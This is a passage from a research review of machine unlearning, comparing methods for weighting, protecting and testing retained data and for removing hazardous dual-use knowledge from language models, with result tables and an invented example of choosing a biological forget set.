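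Weighting examples by similarity preserved more performance than the simpler method of weighting them by loss. After Phi-1.5 unlearned 10% of the authors by gradient ascent, its retained performance was 0.41 with similarity weights, 0.39 without weights and 0.24 with loss-based weights. Liu and colleagues don't compare similarity weights with random ones.

The gains may also come from putting much less weight on forgetting relative to the retain term. If the code follows the published formula, the weights in a batch add up to 1, so the average weight in a batch of 16 is 1/16, whereas ordinary NPO gives every example a weight of 1. A run with every weight set to 1/16 would show how much of the gain comes from similarity. Lowering k from 1 to 0.5 makes the weights more equal. For models that forgot 5% of the authors, this left forget quality at 0.63 on Phi-1.5 but cut it from 0.71 to 0.14 on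 Llama-2-7B. The differences between weights may therefore matter a lot on Llama-2-7B and hardly at all on Phi-1.5.

### Choosing retained examples to protect

A developer can keep the forget set unchanged and give extra protection to the retained data most similar to it. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* does this in two stages. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the first stage raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the 95 unrelated classes steady. It leaves out the other four fish classes because their gradients conflict with forgetting aquarium fish. The second stage trains on those four classes, after removing from each update the part that would change the loss on aquarium fish or on the unrelated classes.

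The model can relearn individual forgotten pictures even if the average forget loss stays steady. If two forgotten pictures both have a loss of 5, training on similar fish could change the losses to 0.1 and 9.9, which leaves the average the same but makes the model recognise one of the pictures again. The second stage therefore also penalises changes in the whole distribution of forget losses, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Without this penalty, the model again recognised more than a tenth of the test pictures of aquarium fish.

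Test accuracy in per cent was as follows (DELETE is another method for removing classes):

| Method | Aquarium fish | The other four kinds of fish | Unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

The method kept nearly all the accuracy on neighbouring fish, whereas DELETE lost almost all of it. It worked less well on photographs of faces, where accuracy fell from 81% to 25% on the forget group and from 90% to 75% on its neighbours.

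These experiments used class labels to identify the neighbours, so they didn't need an entanglement score to find them. The paper also doesn't test the second stage on a random group of retained examples. Without labels, a score such as CLaRE or a one-step trial on a copy of the model could help identify what to protect. Chang and Lee's experiment with language models comes closest to testing such a choice. In that experiment, training on similarly worded questions protected retained knowledge better than training on questions about related people.

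### Choosing retained examples to test

Researchers can also use similarity to choose which retained examples to test for damage. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) took a random forget set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used cosine similarity between hidden states to find each picture's nearest retained neighbour of the same class. Removing duplicates left a test set of 4,575 pictures that should have been the most exposed to damage.

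The nearest neighbours usually lost less accuracy than average. A standard method resets the parameters most important to the forget set, then retrains them on retained data. It left accuracy 0.49 points below the retrained model on the whole retain set but only 0.31 points below it on the nearest neighbours. The neighbours also lost less in nine of the other ten versions of the method. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that pictures in crowded regions are easier to recover during retraining than rare ones because more similar pictures remain.

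Dolgova and Stich found the opposite when they used gradient ascent to remove half of the couches, but those pictures formed one concentrated group and the method had no repair step. A random forget set is spread over all the classes, so most retained pictures probably have a forgotten picture nearby. A developer who tests only the nearest neighbours could therefore miss most of the damage, and should also test a random sample.

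The study's own remedy subtracts each parameter's importance to the retain set from its importance to the forget set before choosing which parameters to reset. This cut the gap on the nearest neighbours from 0.31 to 0.04 points, or from about 14 pictures to two, and the gap on the whole retain set from 0.49 to 0.11 points. The study estimated importance from a random 5,000 retained pictures, which worked slightly better than using all 35,000. It used similarity only to choose the test set, so it did not test whether similarity helps in choosing what to protect.

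### Dual-use science

These choices are hardest in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Someone who checks whether a software patch works and someone who attacks unpatched systems use much of the same vocabulary, code and reasoning. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to separate hazardous from benign uses inside the model with pairs of requests from the same field, one of each kind.

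The method finds the directions in which hidden activations vary most on the benign requests, then allows weight changes only along directions perpendicular to these. In the layers it edits, 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the benign activations' squared length. The other 92% remained free for unlearning, though they are useful only if the hazardous knowledge depends on them.

The results suggest that much of it doesn't. One version of the method subtracts the main hazardous directions from the weights in a single step. For Granite-4.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, protecting more of the benign activations had the following effect:

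| Share of benign activations protected | Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions | MMLU accuracy | MMLU points lost per hazardous point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.4% | 52.4% | – |
| 90% | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.8 |
| 95% | 31.5% | 41.1% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 36.0% | 47.9% | 1.9 |

Increasing the protection reduced both damage and removal, and the ratio between them barely changed. The protection seems to have weakened the whole intervention instead of separating hazardous knowledge from the rest. Ronchetti notes that general accuracy fell in every case where hazardous accuracy fell substantially.

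A second version, which trains a small set of added parameters, worked better on open-ended requests. After unlearning, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of the hazardous requests, down from 22.5%. Its accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model had mostly become more likely to refuse. The benign requests don't show whether useful knowledge survived, because the study counts any answer to them as a success, even a wrong one.

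### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to reduce a model's biological risk and has two candidate forget sets. Experts have estimated how much of the total hazard each set covers, and a predictor has estimated each set's ρ, the ratio of damage to forgetting, on textbook virology. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Set A: laboratory methods | Set B: records of an old weapons programme |
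|---|---|---|
| Share of the hazard covered | 60% | 15% |
| Predicted ρ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rise in virology perplexity if forget perplexity quadruples | 100% | 15% |
| Hazard covered divided by ρ | 120 | 150 |

B is the better choice by the last row because it removes more hazard per unit of damage, but it leaves 85% of the hazard in place. If the developer has decided to remove at least half, B doesn't remove enough, however little damage it does.

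The last row is also sensitive to errors in ρ. Su and colleagues' predictor had an average error of 0.07 in ρ on a new topic for gradient ascent on Llama. B's value in the last row would be 88, below A's, if its true ρ were 0.17, and 500 if it were 0.03. Because the row divides by ρ, which is small for weakly entangled sets, prediction error can make those sets look excellent or mediocre by chance.

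It is safer to use the score to compare forget sets that cover the same hazard. The developer might split A into a general part and a specialised part, and find that the specialised part covers 50% of the hazard with a predicted ρ of 0.3. Unlearning only the specialised part would meet the requirement and raise virology perplexity by about 52% instead of 100%. Because unlearning tends to spread through a whole topic, the developer would still need to add the general part to the retain set and run a trial.

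### The trouble with easy targets

The main objection to choosing targets by entanglement is that it favours knowledge that is easy to remove, which may not be the most dangerous knowledge. In dual-use fields, the more dangerous knowledge may even be harder to remove, because general laboratory or programming skills contribute to many kinds of harm and are also tied to much legitimate work. Liu and colleagues' weighting has the same preference, since it gives the least weight to the forget examples that most resemble retained data. This makes sense when the goal is to match a retrained model, but it could be a serious mistake when the goal is to remove a hazardous ability.

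A model might also rebuild what it has lost from the benign knowledge that remains. Zhao and colleagues saw a simple version of this in image classifiers. SalUn lowered accuracy on the least memorised images, but that accuracy rose again while the model was unlearning the other groups, even though it was no longer training on the least memorised ones. It could recognise them from what it had learned from similar images. A language model could perhaps work out a missing step in a procedure from textbook facts, or from material that a user supplies. For hazardous knowledge this is a conjecture, but entanglement scores wouldn't detect the problem, because they compare how a model represents or processes two sets of data and don't test what it can infer from one about the other.

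The best reply is that a developer can respond to a high score by using a different safeguard instead of leaving the knowledge alone. In the invented example, if removing any version of set A does too much damage, the developer could restrict who can use the model's biology abilities, monitor requests, or filter hazardous documents out of the next model's training data. Filtering avoids the damaging update because the next model never learns from those documents. It is especially relevant to models with public weights, since users can remove restrictions that sit outside the model.

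Filtering also has drawbacks. It requires a new training run, and the developer needs an entanglement score before that run, perhaps from an earlier or smaller model whose entanglement might be different. The filter also has to sort the same dual-use material, so it will discard some useful science or let some hazardous text through. A filtered model still learns the benign parts of hazardous knowledge, so the developer would have to test whether it can combine them.
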